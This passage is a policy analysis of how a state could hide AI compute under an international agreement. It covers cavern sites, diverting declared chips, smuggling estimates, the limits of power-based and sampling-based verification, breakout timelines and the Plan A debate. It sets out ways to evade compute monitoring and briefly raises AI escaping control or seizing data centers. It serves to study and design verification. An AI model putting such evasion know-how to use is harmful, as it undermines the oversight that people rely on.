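These gains help a covert program catch up only when a cap stops its rivals from using the same methods on more chips. They also reduce how large a hidden site must be to matter.

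It is uncertain how much of this progress a covert program could use. A small team can copy a new model architecture or training method from a published paper. A large collection of training tasks, or software tuned to a particular chip, is harder to copy. Some methods also save much more computation in very large models than in small ones, so a program with few chips would gain less from them even if it knew every detail.

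The share that a covert program can use matters enormously. Suppose total progress is threefold a year and the program can use only part of it, measured on a logarithmic scale. The shares below are illustrations, not estimates:

| Share of progress the program can use | Gain per year | Gain over three years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1× | 1.4× |
| 50% | 1.7× | 5× |
| 100% | 3× | 27× |

The low figure may be too pessimistic for a well-run program. Some discoveries take large experiments to make but can be used without them, so the program could let open laboratories run the experiments and then read the results.

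An agreement could keep a covert program from drawing on outside research by restricting publication and research, as Scher and colleagues propose. The program would then need its own researchers and would have to divide its chips between experiments and training. If it used half of its chips for experiments, its main training run would take twice as long. Epoch AI expects even open developers to find fewer new methods if they are limited to fewer or smaller experiments.

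### The price of a year

In the Carnegie Endowment's June 2026 model, opening a 100 MW American data center a year late has a commercial cost of about $550 million, or 5.5% of the data center's lifetime value. Doubling its electricity price would cost $441 million, and losing typical state tax breaks would cost $338 million.

A year's delay loses about $550 million, much less than a year's revenue at full capacity, when the site would earn nearly $200 million a month. The loss is smaller because, in the model, delay mostly postpones the revenue and many of the costs together. The model discounts money by about 6% for each year it is delayed, so postponing $10 billion of value by a year loses about $570 million.

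Scaling the price up to 150 MW gives about $825 million for each year of delay, so the 11 extra months for a cavern would cost roughly $750 million. Carnegie's site uses newer chips than the reference site, and scaling by computing capacity instead of power gives about $450 million. Both figures are well above the $270 million cost of digging the cavern.

The model values computing at what companies pay to rent chips, but a covert program has no customers and so loses no revenue. The model also leaves out any military or political advantage from having a better AI system than a rival. During a race, a site that opens two years late loses about a tenth of its commercial value but five sixths of its relative size. Under a freeze, the commercial loss is the same, but the site loses no relative size.

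The state's deadline can matter more than the construction delay or the pace of frontier AI. If the state wants a model ready for a war it expects in three years, a site that opens after 40 months is too late. If it only wants insurance in case the agreement collapses, it may accept a delay that would bankrupt a company.

### Building before signing

A state can avoid most of these delays by starting to build before there is an agreement. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives states 120 days to move their chip clusters into declared sites. Colossus 1 took 122 days to build without concealment, so a state that started a large hidden site only after signing would still be building it when the deadline passed.

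The AI Futures Project's *Additional research for Plan A* considers a competent, covert Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal. It estimates with 80% confidence that the effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A year is too short to build a 150 MW cavern, so the chips would have to go into small sites, old mines or existing buildings, or wait in storage.

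Chips can disappear from official records years in advance. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is more than six times what the reference site would hold and about a third of China's total computing. Most buyers presumably wanted the chips for ordinary business, so the smuggling is evidence that a state could gather a hidden stock, but not that China has done so.

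Preparing a hidden site early costs less than it may seem, because the site is legal and can do useful work until the agreement takes effect. If no agreement comes, the state has wasted only the extra money it spent on hiding the site.

A state can also build too early, because the largest AI sites keep getting larger until the agreement stops their growth. In September 2024, a site of 100,000 H100e equaled the largest in the world. A state that had hidden a site of that size then, added nothing, and signed a freeze today would start with about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. To do better, it would have to keep bringing in new chips, and each delivery is another chance for someone to notice.

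A state that finishes construction before the search begins still leaves evidence. Epoch AI notes that low-resolution satellite images are available about every three days, weather permitting, and a verifier could search years of them. A 7-hectare heap of broken rock, like the one from a 150 MW cavern, would be more than 25 pixels across in an image with 10-meter pixels. The verifier would still have to distinguish it from the waste of all the quarries and road tunnels dug in the same years.

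## Diverting declared data centers or their chips

A state with declared data centers could cheat without digging an underground site. It could secretly use the data centers for forbidden training, or secretly remove chips and run them elsewhere. Both are called diversion. It could also openly abandon the agreement and use all its chips for forbidden work, which is called breakout.

Nuclear inspectors face similar problems. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear programs into weapons programs. It looks for diversion of declared uranium and plutonium, and separately for undeclared facilities. Baker and colleagues adapted their framework for AI from one the agency uses. Diversion is usually easier to find than an undeclared facility, because inspectors can compare what is at a site with what should be there. But an AI chip can switch from legal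 to forbidden work within minutes, without leaving its rack, whereas a state has to process nuclear material for weeks or months before using it in a bomb.

The penalties differ greatly between these routes:

| Route | Extra money | Lost efficiency | Limit on size | Time before training starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New hidden site with its own chips | About $270 million for a cavern | 0–11% with water or air cooling | Probably 15–150 MW | 25–40 months for a 150 MW cavern |
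| Secret use of a declared site | Almost none | Little | The computing that inspectors cannot account for | Days |
| Removing chips to a hidden site | The same as a new hidden site, plus the legal work the chips would have done | The same as a new hidden site | The chips that inspectors do not miss, or the hidden site's power if that is less | The same as a new hidden site, unless it is already built |
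| Breakout | None for hiding, but possibly sanctions or an attack | None | All declared computing | Days to weeks |

### Forbidden work at a declared site

Secret use avoids every cost of construction, but the state has to do the work in front of monitors. In the framework of Baker and colleagues, a verifier who wants to rule it out has to be confident that:

1. the building holds no AI chips beyond the declared clusters;
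2. the declared jobs ran as the owner described them;
3. those jobs were legal;
4. the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did.

For the last of these, inspectors have to estimate how much work the chips did, for example from their power draw. Any error in the estimate leaves room for a hidden run. For a state with two million declared H100e, each doing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the room would be:

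| Share of computing unaccounted for | H100e | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁵ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |
| 1% | 20,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 19 months |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 6 days | 2 months | 16 years |

These times assume that all the unexplained computing could go into one run, which is the worst case for the verifier.

An error of 1% might be tolerable under a limit of 10²⁷ operations, but not under one of 10²⁴. To make a secret run of 10²⁴ operations take a year, inspectors would have to account for all but about 32 (0.0016%) of the two million H100e. Good electricity meters are accurate only to a few tenths of a percent, and converting power into operations adds more error. Inspectors therefore cannot enforce the strictest proposals by measuring totals.

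The limit also affects how often inspectors must check. The nuclear agency aims to detect a diversion of separated plutonium within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon in weeks, but allows about a year for low-enriched uranium. Monthly checks would interrupt a four-month run, but a three-hour run would be over long before the next check.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya also concludes that totals are not enough. He proposes devices that record the data passing between chips, so that inspectors can identify each piece of work. The owner keeps the records, and the verifier receives only a cryptographic fingerprint of each, which would expose any later change. The verifier picks records at random, and a sealed computer checks them and reports only the kind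 of answer both sides agreed to in advance. This protects trade secrets, which matters because few companies would let a rival government read their models.

If 1% of the recorded jobs are forbidden, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 0.1% are, the sample has to be about 3,000 for the same chance. Cankaya expects a system to screen millions of jobs a day, so checking samples of this size would be easy.

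False alarms are harder to deal with. A record may fail to match for innocent reasons, such as a computer error. If inspectors checked a million jobs a day and one in 100,000 failed by accident, they would have ten unexplained failures daily. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system beforehand to learn what ordinary faults look like, and to agree on how to investigate failures. Otherwise a cheater could blame a failed check on a malfunction, or the agreement could collapse over a genuine fault.

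### How ready the monitoring is

The methods that depend on people are the closest to ready. The three that Baker and colleagues count are whistleblower programs, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work. None needs new technology, but nobody knows how often they would catch a determined state.

The technical methods are less mature. Inspectors could fit network recorders and power sensors to existing chips, though researchers have yet to solve several problems with analyzing the data. Security features inside the chips could eventually give the clearest view of what the chips are doing. Nvidia, Google and Huawei have released or announced versions, and the UK AI Security Institute has used some in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. But owners might have to replace chips that lack good security features, and Baker and colleagues expect hackers to be able to defeat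 current versions. In 2025 they judged that a cheater could probably get around both the attached devices and the built-in features until research had advanced substantially. They had found a plausible solution to every problem they identified, but many of the solutions had not been built or stress-tested.

A year later, Astral Codex Ten still estimated that the necessary technology was one to two years away. Cankaya hopes inspectors could install a system within weeks or months, because in principle they could build it from parts already on sale. It would also need guards and physical inspections, since he doubts that tamper-proof seals alone could stop a capable state.

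Researchers are fairly optimistic about verification in the longer term, though most of the systems they are judging do not exist yet. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, concluded that with certain preparations the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, describes workable approaches and argues that research now would reduce the cost and the security worries.

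Money is unlikely to be the obstacle to monitoring. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. Their summary puts the initial monitoring hardware at single-digit billions of dollars, or perhaps 0.1 to 1% of the price of each new data center. At Abilene, that percentage would be $31 million to $312 million.

Until the verification equipment works, inspectors could switch off any chips whose work they cannot check, which is the fallback Koopmanschap and Barten rely on. But a 100 MW site can earn nearly $200 million a month, so governments would be under pressure to leave unverified sites running. Secret use would therefore be most tempting in the first year or two of an agreement.

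Monitoring does not have to be perfect to deter a state that wants to stay covert. Cankaya uses a simple condition from cryptography:

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > expected gain

To deter a violation that inspectors have a 95% chance of catching, the punishment needs to be only slightly larger than the gain, but if the chance is 10%, it must be more than ten times the gain. A state that expects a decisive advantage might therefore risk secret use even when monitoring is fairly good.

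### Removing the chips

A state that removes chips from a declared site saves the cost of buying new ones, but it still has to spend money and time setting up a hidden site to run them. It also loses the use of those chips for legal computing.

Counting chips is much easier than checking what they do. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing, inspectors who check 60 at random have a 95% chance of finding a gap. If 1% are missing, they need to check about 300 for the same chance. Inspectors can also still find the gap a year later, whereas a forbidden job might finish in three hours.

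Chips also leave declared data centers for legitimate reasons. At the illustrative 5% failure rate used earlier, a state with two million chips would scrap 100,000 a year, enough to fill the reference site. A register would therefore have to list each chip until inspectors saw it destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors keep track of material in waste.

Once such a register exists, a state that removes chips has to pay to build a hidden site and also risks failing an inventory check. Removing them makes more sense before the register starts, when nobody has an agreed count to compare with.

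### Estimates of chip smuggling to China

The best evidence on how many chips can be secretly diverted comes from smuggling in violation of American export controls, which have barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Epoch AI used two methods to reach its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents.

Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 about chips leaving legal supply chains. Together, they allege that chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s were diverted or disappeared. Two cases make up nearly 90% of this total. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not ruled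 on most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

Epoch AI then adjusted for false or exaggerated reports and for undetected smuggling. It assumed that authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of the total, with a range of 10 to 80%. It based this partly on how often investigators catch tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimated total is eight times larger at a 10% detection rate than at 80%.

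The other method starts with the sellers in China's gray market, dozens of whom reporters found. For 2024, Epoch AI multiplied a likely number of sellers (38 to 150) by a likely number of chips each handled in a year (about 200 to 12,000). It then added an allowance for buyers who arranged their own imports.

| Estimate of chips smuggled through 2025 | Median | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from diversion cases | 530,000 H100e | 180,000–1.6 million |
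| Epoch AI, from sellers in China | 700,000 H100e | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | 660,000 H100e | 290,000–1.6 million |
| ChinaTalk | 452,000 H100e | 194,000–1.3 million |

These estimates roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they are not independent. Some of the same chips appear in both of Epoch AI's methods. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, uses an earlier estimate for 2024 that also inspired Epoch's market calculation. A single news story can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

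ChinaTalk also questions how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters, because Nvidia would not repair them. Other engineers may be able to repair them, but outsiders don't know how well. Poor repairs would make a covert program less efficient even if it got the chips for free.

### Traced and untraced chips

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to unnamed Chinese owners and 3.36 million to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million untraced.

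Most untraced chips probably sit in the ordinary data centers of companies too small to publish their purchases. A verifier with access to sales records could find many of them quickly. Rodriguez and Cox say in the interview with Kokotajlo that about 99% of AI computing is in large data centers that states could declare. The AI Futures Project estimates that governments working together could track down 98.5% of all chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million chips would still be about 300,000, enough for three reference sites.

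An inspector would need to know both who owns a chip and where it is, and tracing the owner does not reveal the location. Epoch AI has traced more than three quarters of the world's AI chips to owners, but its database of data centers covers less than half of the world's AI computing.

The uncertainty matters most on the day an agreement begins, when each state declares what it has. ChinaTalk estimates China's computing at 1.8 to 4.8 million H100e, including about a million that Chinese companies rent abroad. If China left 300,000 H100e out of its declaration, nobody could tell from these public figures. Nuclear inspectors have had some success detecting incomplete declarations. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium in a single campaign, but chemical samples showed that there had been more than one. Chips leave no such physical record, so inspectors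 would depend on records from factories, sellers and customs offices.

### What smuggling implies for an agreement

Smuggling under export controls is easier in several ways than cheating under an agreement would be. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China, so dealers can advertise, and the authorities there have no duty to stop them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that past smuggling of American technology to China rarely led to penalties.

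American officials also have little control over a chip after its sale. Exporters are supposed to know who the final user is, but the *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) from C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, finds that enforcement is still patchy among resellers and distributors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that the license conditions on the H200 chips that the United States now allows China to buy are also hard to audit and enforce. An agreement with a chip register and inspectors in China would address both weaknesses. The Megaspeed case suggests how, since comparing imports with a count at the data centers revealed a gap of 50,000 chips, though the count could not show where they had gone.

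Smuggled chips are also not hidden from the Chinese government. It might declare many of them if it signed an agreement, so the full 660,000 is not a good estimate of a covert program's stock.

In other respects, smuggling could understate the problem. Smugglers are mostly private companies, while a cheating state would have an intelligence service and control its own customs. China also makes its own chips, about 904,000 H100e so far by ChinaTalk's estimate. These never cross a border where foreign officials could record them, so inspectors would need access to the factories' records.

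Renting computers abroad is now among the easiest ways for restricted buyers to get advanced computing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. If an agreement closed that option, demand for diverted chips could rise. The smuggling figures are therefore good evidence that hundreds of thousands of chips can move without prompt detection when nobody counts them at their destination, but they do not show what rate of loss a verifier should expect once inspectors start counting.

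### Breakout

A state that breaks out of the agreement removes the inspectors, stops the permitted computing and starts a forbidden run, without needing to hide it. The next table compares how long each route takes to complete 10²⁷ operations. It allows up to a month to prepare for a breakout and assumes a single cluster of a million H100e, about the size of Abilene.

| Route | Preparation | Training | Total |
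|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden site of 100,000 H100e in a new cavern | 25–40 months | 4 months | 29–44 months |
| Secret use of 100,000 H100e at declared sites | Days | 4 months | About 4 months |
| Breakout with 1 million H100e | Up to a month | 12 days | 2–6 weeks |

The other parties would know about a breakout almost at once, so success depends on whether the state gains its advantage before they respond. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran wanted a breakout to take at least a year. An AI agreement would give a year's warning of a run of 10²⁷ operations only if the state had no more than about 32,000 H100e in working order. Any country with a large AI industry would have far more.

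An agreement could realistically end. Astral Codex Ten points out that Russia and the United States kept up their nuclear arms treaties for decades before suspending the last one in 2023 and letting it expire in 2026, while the Iran deal lasted barely two years.

### The "dry tinder" objection

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the AI Futures Project's Plan A would make breakout more dangerous by letting declared computing grow. He compares the new data centers to dry tinder piled up inside a city while its people hold back a fire at the gates. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and improve themselves faster and faster.

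Under the plan, computing grows about 100-fold between 2030 and 2033, and about 100-fold again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal failed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 times (5²) faster than without the deal, and if it failed in 2040, about 600 times (5⁴) faster. A process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Developers would also have published research methods that the agreement bans, and a state that broke out could start using them immediately.

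A commenter on the copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* at the web forum LessWrong objects that more chips cannot speed up some steps, such as an experiment that needs a week to give a result. This is a good reason to doubt the most extreme figure. If a tenth of the year consists of such waiting, the process would take about 50 days in 2033 and 37 days in 2040. That is much slower than Davidson's figures, but still far quicker than building a hidden site.

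The AI Futures Project proposes making the growth reversible. Kokotajlo says that if the deal breaks down, the parties should destroy the data centers built since it began, which would return everyone to roughly where they started. To allow this, each side would put its data centers where the other could reach them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the other side to keep running.

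Davidson doubts that the parties could detect a violation and destroy the sites within days, but he is most worried that they would choose not to destroy them. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side holding back for fear of retaliation, whereas this deal requires the side that has kept the agreement to attack, knowing that it will lose its own data centers too. China would have an extra reason to hesitate, because by Davidson's figures, destroying the new sites in 2040 would cut its computing from about half of America's to a tenth. The computing that remained would reflect what each country held before the deal.

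Davidson leans toward stopping the growth of computing and letting software improve slowly. A freeze gives a slow hidden program more time to matter, but it also limits what a state could use if it broke out of the agreement. A state with two million declared H100e would have only those, rather than the 200 million it would have after 100-fold growth. Davidson would start with the freeze because governments could lift it later if they found a reliable way to stop a breakout. If they let computing grow first, they would have to destroy valuable data centers to reverse that growth.

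## How much compute a covert program could field in total

The sites a state can hide and the chips it can collect both limit the size of a covert program. The most detailed public estimate of the chip stock comes from *AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project that follows the group's Plan A up to superintelligence in 2040.

### The AI Futures Project's estimate

80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, describes how his team tried to work out what a government could do undetected, because they assume that the two countries don't trust each other at all. In one case, the Chinese Communist Party builds a covert data center underneath a hydroelectric power station. The team worked out how much power it would need, how smuggled chips would reach it, and how fast its AI research would advance with them.

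The main estimate, mentioned earlier, is for a competent Chinese effort that begins a year before the deal. The 80% interval is 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing, and the median is about 1.5 million H100e before allowing for later detection. The estimate assumes that the United States also carries out its side of Plan A competently. One branch of the scenario uses a smaller program of about 500,000 H100e, in a world with about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029.

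These figures are consistent if the world has about 400 million H100e when the deal begins. The interval's geometric midpoint is 0.37%, and 0.37% of 400 million is 1.5 million. At the recent growth rate of 2.5-fold a year, a world stock of 200 million H100e at the start of 2029 would reach 400 million about nine months later.

The estimate would be much smaller for an agreement signed now. The world has about 20 million advanced AI chips. If each counts as one H100e, the same percentages give 20,000 to 280,000 H100e, or between a fifth of the reference site's compute and almost three times as much. Public smuggling allegations cover almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025, which is about the top of this range. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* puts that total at a quarter of what China had legally imported or made by then, which implies a legal stock of about 1.2 million H100e. A hidden stock of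 1.5 million is therefore plausible only after several more years of growth.

The estimate for a covert program is separate from the 1.5% of chips that the two governments could not trace. With 400 million H100e in the world, 1.5% would be 6 million, four times the median estimate, but a state would still have to get hold of those chips before it could use them in secret.

The estimate is uncertain, and the top of its interval is 14 times the bottom. Members of the team that produced it had different intuitions about covert projects while they were writing, and they think further work could improve the analysis significantly. The estimate also depends on how competently the United States searches, so a poorly run search could leave China with more than 1.4%.

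### Fitting the chips into hidden sites

The AI Futures Project bases its estimates on chips, so its figures can be checked against the limits on power and siting. The table uses the facility power per H100e from earlier sections: 2.31 kilowatts for Huawei's Ascend chips, 1.5 for H100s, and 0.385 for the chips planned for Narvik. The last column assumes that a verifier has a 5% chance of finding each 50 MW site, independently of the others.

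| Program | Chips | Facility power | Sites of 15 MW | Sites of 50 MW | Sites of 150 MW | All 50 MW sites stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | Huawei Ascend | 1,155 MW | 77 | 24 | 8 | 29% |
| 500,000 H100e | H100 | 750 MW | 50 | 15 | 5 | 46% |
| 500,000 H100e | Narvik's | 193 MW | 13 | 4 | 2 | 81% |
| 1.5 million H100e | Huawei Ascend | 3,465 MW | 231 | 70 | 24 | 3% |
| 1.5 million H100e | H100 | 2,250 MW | 150 | 45 | 15 | 10% |
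| 1.5 million H100e | Narvik's | 578 MW | 39 | 12 | 4 | 54% |

A covert program's power needs depend even more on the type of chip it uses than on its total computing capacity. A program using Narvik's chips with the capacity of 1.5 million H100s needs less power than one using 500,000 actual H100s.

Ten hidden sites of 50 MW each would give a state 500 MW, enough to run about 220,000 H100e of Huawei's chips, 330,000 of H100s, or 1.3 million of Narvik's. With 500,000 H100e of the newest chips, the state would run out of chips before it filled the sites. With 1.5 million, its chips would roughly match the sites' capacity. With either of the older types, it would run out of sites first.

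Chips diverted in 2029 would probably be efficient. If the world's stock grows from 20 million to 400 million H100e by then, 95% of it will be newer than anything running today. Chips from China's own factories may be less efficient, though, and those are the easiest for China to divert.

A year's head start is too short to finish even a 50 MW cavern, so most of the stock would be in storage or in existing buildings when the agreement took effect.

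The hydroelectric station in Kokotajlo's example would relax the limits on power and cooling, because a larger site would also have more turbine water to carry off its heat. Digging would still limit the size, since a single cavern for 578 MW would take about four years at the pace assumed earlier. Few dams are that large, and inspectors could compare the water passing through each one with the electricity it delivers to the grid.

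### What the program could train

The next table gives the program's output if it ran all its chips for a year. The ranges use the two speeds from earlier sections, 4 × 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ useful operations per H100e per second.

| Program | Operations per year | Runs the size of Grok 4 per year | Time to 10²⁴ | Time to 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | 0.6–1.6 × 10²⁸ | 13–32 | 33–83 minutes | 23–58 days |
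| 1.5 million H100e | 1.9–4.7 × 10²⁸ | 38–95 | 11–28 minutes | 8–19 days |

If a single run were split across ten sites on ordinary links, the cautious penalty factor of 1.57 would lower these outputs by about a third. Even so, either program could exceed the loosest proposed training limit several times a year.

The median program would have slightly more computing than Colossus 2, which is frontier-scale by today's standards but would be much less impressive by late 2029. If the largest training runs grow 3.6- to 5-fold a year from Grok 4 in mid-2025, the record by then will be between 1.6 × 10²⁹ and 7 × 10²⁹ operations. At the faster computing speed, 1.5 million H100e would need 3 to 15 years to perform that many operations.

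The program would also need chips for research. Kokotajlo estimates that leading AI companies use perhaps half of their computing for research and training and the rest for customers. A covert program would have no customers, so it could devote roughly twice the share of its chips to research and training. If a program of 500,000 H100e set aside half its chips for experiments, it could run about 7,900 experiments a year of 10²⁴ operations each at the faster speed, or only eight of 10²⁷. It could test many ideas at small scale but could rarely check whether they worked in a large model. If it wanted AI agents to do some of the research, they would need chips as well.

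### Why the authors expect slow progress

One commenter on the AI Futures Project scenario Plan A read its covert branch as saying that the hidden program matches top human experts in about 2043 and reaches superintelligence a year later. Without a deal, the open race would have produced superintelligence in 2031, about a year after the pause takes full effect. The commenter asked why a year's work should take the hidden program more than ten years. A scenario author replied that computing is a key driver of AI progress and the program would have very little of it.

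The covert project's 500,000 H100e in the branch are 1/400 of the world's computing and 1/200 of the amount projected for AI research. But no single company has all of that research computing. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a member of the team says that a covert project would have about 1/30 of the computing that the leading labs had before the deal. This ratio is the most useful because it compares the covert project with an organization that could have done the work.

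The team's rule of thumb that ten times the computing makes an intelligence explosion five times faster gives roughly the same answer as the scenario. With 30 times less computing, research would be about 11 times slower (5 raised to the power log₁₀ 30), so a year's work would take 11 years. The result is sensitive to the rule:

| Speedup from ten times the computing | Time to do one year of a leading lab's work | Time to do three months of it |
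|---|---|---|
| 2× | 2.8 years | 8 months |
| 3× | 5 years | 15 months |
| 5× | 11 years | 2.7 years |
| 10× | 30 years | 7.5 years |

Nobody has measured this speedup for research that AI systems do mostly by themselves. If progress depends more on good ideas than on experiments, the top rows are more accurate and a hidden program could finish within a few years.

The authors also expect the program to have trouble getting help from legal AI systems. By the mid-2030s in Plan A, companies offer models as good as top human experts, but monitors watch how customers use them and would notice AI research. The authors put the chance that a covert project reaches the level of top human experts undetected before 2040 at around 10%, and the chance that the deal collapses or is seriously weakened in that period at about 50%.

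Kokotajlo thinks a small covert program would be too small to pose much of a threat for a couple of years, but could do "all sorts of things" over decades. This is one reason Plan A has an end date. Astral Codex Ten reports that a military AI project with 1.5% of the world's computing would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage, so the parties should get what they want from the deal before then.

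### Share of computing and absolute capability

The argument so far treats AI development as a contest in which the cheater has to outrun everyone else. A small share is less reassuring if the danger begins at some fixed level of ability. Suppose a program with 1.5 million H100e is hidden when the world has 400 million:

| What the parties do with declared computing | Declared H100e | Hidden share | Hidden operations per year |
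|---|---|---|---|
| Let it grow 100-fold, as Plan A does by 2033 | 40 billion | 0.004% | 1.9–4.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Freeze it | 400 million | 0.4% | 1.9–4.7 × 10²⁸ |
| Destroy 99% of it | 4 million | 27% | 1.9–4.7 × 10²⁸ |

The hidden program can train the same models in each case. The hidden share matters if the main fear is that a cheater will overpower its rivals, because the rivals' own AI systems can help defend them. The last column matters more if the fear is that an AI system will escape control or help design a weapon that no defense can stop.

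A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* cited a figure from *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the same group, in which a fictional company uses 4 × 10²⁸ operations to create a superintelligent system called Agent-5. A hidden program with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100 chips could perform that many operations in 10 to 25 months, and one with the equivalent of 500,000 could do so in two and a half to six years. But in the scenario an earlier AI, Agent-4, designs Agent-5, so a covert program would first have to build something like Agent-4, and that might take most of its computing.

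Kokotajlo replies to such worries that if a hidden program could reach superintelligence in two years with so few chips, the leading companies could do it in a few months with theirs (a little over two months by the rule of thumb above). Someone who thinks 100,000 hidden chips are enough for disaster should therefore be even more alarmed by the present race. If progress is instead slow and needs a lot of computing, he argues, an agreement is fairly easy to enforce.

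This is a good argument for preferring an imperfect agreement to none. It is a weaker argument that the agreement would hold, because the hidden program would continue after the leading companies had stopped at the agreed ceiling. If a few months of work by a large company is enough, the hidden program needs only a few years.

### More efficient algorithms

Several critics of Plan A think that better algorithms will make small stocks of chips dangerous. One commenter on the AI Futures Project scenario expects researchers to discover and publish a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wants governments to restrict the publication of AI research, as the United States has restricted work on military radar and nuclear weapons. Plan A instead requires companies to publish their methods.

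Another commenter replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small laboratory is unlikely to find a shortcut. When someone else suggested that a covert project might build a brain-like system, a member of the team answered that people have long been able to think about such designs without success, and that sudden improvements that work with far less computing than the frontier uses have been rare. This makes a sudden breakthrough unlikely in any given year, but more likely at some point in the ten years that Plan A has to last.

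Steady improvement in methods may be the larger problem. Once methods become 30 times more efficient, a program with one-thirtieth of the computing a leading lab had before the agreement can match what that lab could do then. That takes about three years at the historical rate of threefold a year, or about 19 years if the rate slows to 1.2-fold.

This is why Plan A restricts algorithmic progress. Publishing research is supposed to help slow it, since companies have less reason to pay for research that rivals can use at once. According to a commenter who interviewed him, one Plan A author accepts that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

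A skeptic in the same discussion doubts that regulators can do it. He imagines an understaffed agency that takes months to notice a new training method, by which time everyone is using it, and thinks such a system could at most halve the rate of progress. Halving the historical rate on a logarithmic scale leaves growth of about 1.7-fold a year. The hidden program would then make up the factor of 30 in about six years, well before 2040. This generously assumes that it can use every published method on its smaller clusters. Even so, the 10% estimate looks too low if regulators perform no better than the skeptic expects.

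Astral Codex Ten warns that if hardware becomes cheap enough for academic-grade machines to train dangerous AI, no agreement between countries that distrust each other will work, because anyone could hide a few such machines.

### When everyone else has stopped

The skeptic would control objects instead of ideas, by having the parties destroy many existing chips and the factories and machines that make new ones. He estimates that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years. One author agreed that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but raised the problem of covert projects. A hidden project with 100,000 chips would bring little strategic advantage under Plan A, but might bring a lot under a full shutdown. By 2040, it could have made its methods 10 or 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, with nobody ahead of it.

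The skeptic is less afraid of this, partly because he thinks a government that had agreed to destroy its own chip factories would probably fear AI too much to cheat. He puts the chance that spies would expose a covert project at over 70%, and expects other countries to bomb it if it were exposed. He also thinks a clever AI would have less to work with after a shutdown. Under Plan A it could try to take over part of a vast network of data centers and robot factories, but after a shutdown it would have to build them where others could see. Another commenter answered that fear alone would not prevent cheating, because each country would still gain power from having a somewhat better AI than its rival.

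The hidden stock would also shrink as chips failed. The skeptic believes that most chips break after about five years of use, which would end a program that needed more than ten years. The failure rates used earlier as illustrations are lower. At 5% a year, half the chips would still work after 13 years, and at 10% a quarter would.

One participant expects hidden computing to also shrink during a long shutdown as new leaders and staff change their minds, insiders leak, owners sell chips to buy-back programs, and intelligence agencies keep looking. If that is right, the world would have less computing when AI development resumed than when it stopped. The author who raised the problem of covert projects said it was not obvious which plan would work better against them.

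## Which states the costs would deter

A government deciding whether to hide computing has to weigh what it might gain against what it might lose. Adding the program's cost to Cankaya's condition for deterring secret use gives a simple model, in which the government refrains from cheating when:

expected gain < program cost + (chance of discovery × loss if discovered)

The expected gain already allows for the chance that the program produces nothing useful. The program cost includes the chips and everything the state spends on hiding them. The loss covers sanctions, lost trade, and whatever rivals do once they no longer feel bound by the agreement.

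### Two worked examples

The dollar figures for gains and losses below are illustrations. The great power hides 500,000 H100e in fifteen sites of 50 MW each. Chips and buildings cost $15 billion at the reference site's prices, and concealment adds an assumed $5 billion. It gains a 5% chance of an advantage worth $10 trillion. The smaller state hides 10,000 H100e at one 15 MW site and pays double the reference price because it has to smuggle the chips. Its loss equals a tenth of a $50 billion economy for four years.

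| | Great power | Smaller state |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $500 billion | $3 billion |
| Program cost | $20 billion | $0.6 billion |
| Loss if discovered | $1,000 billion | $20 billion |
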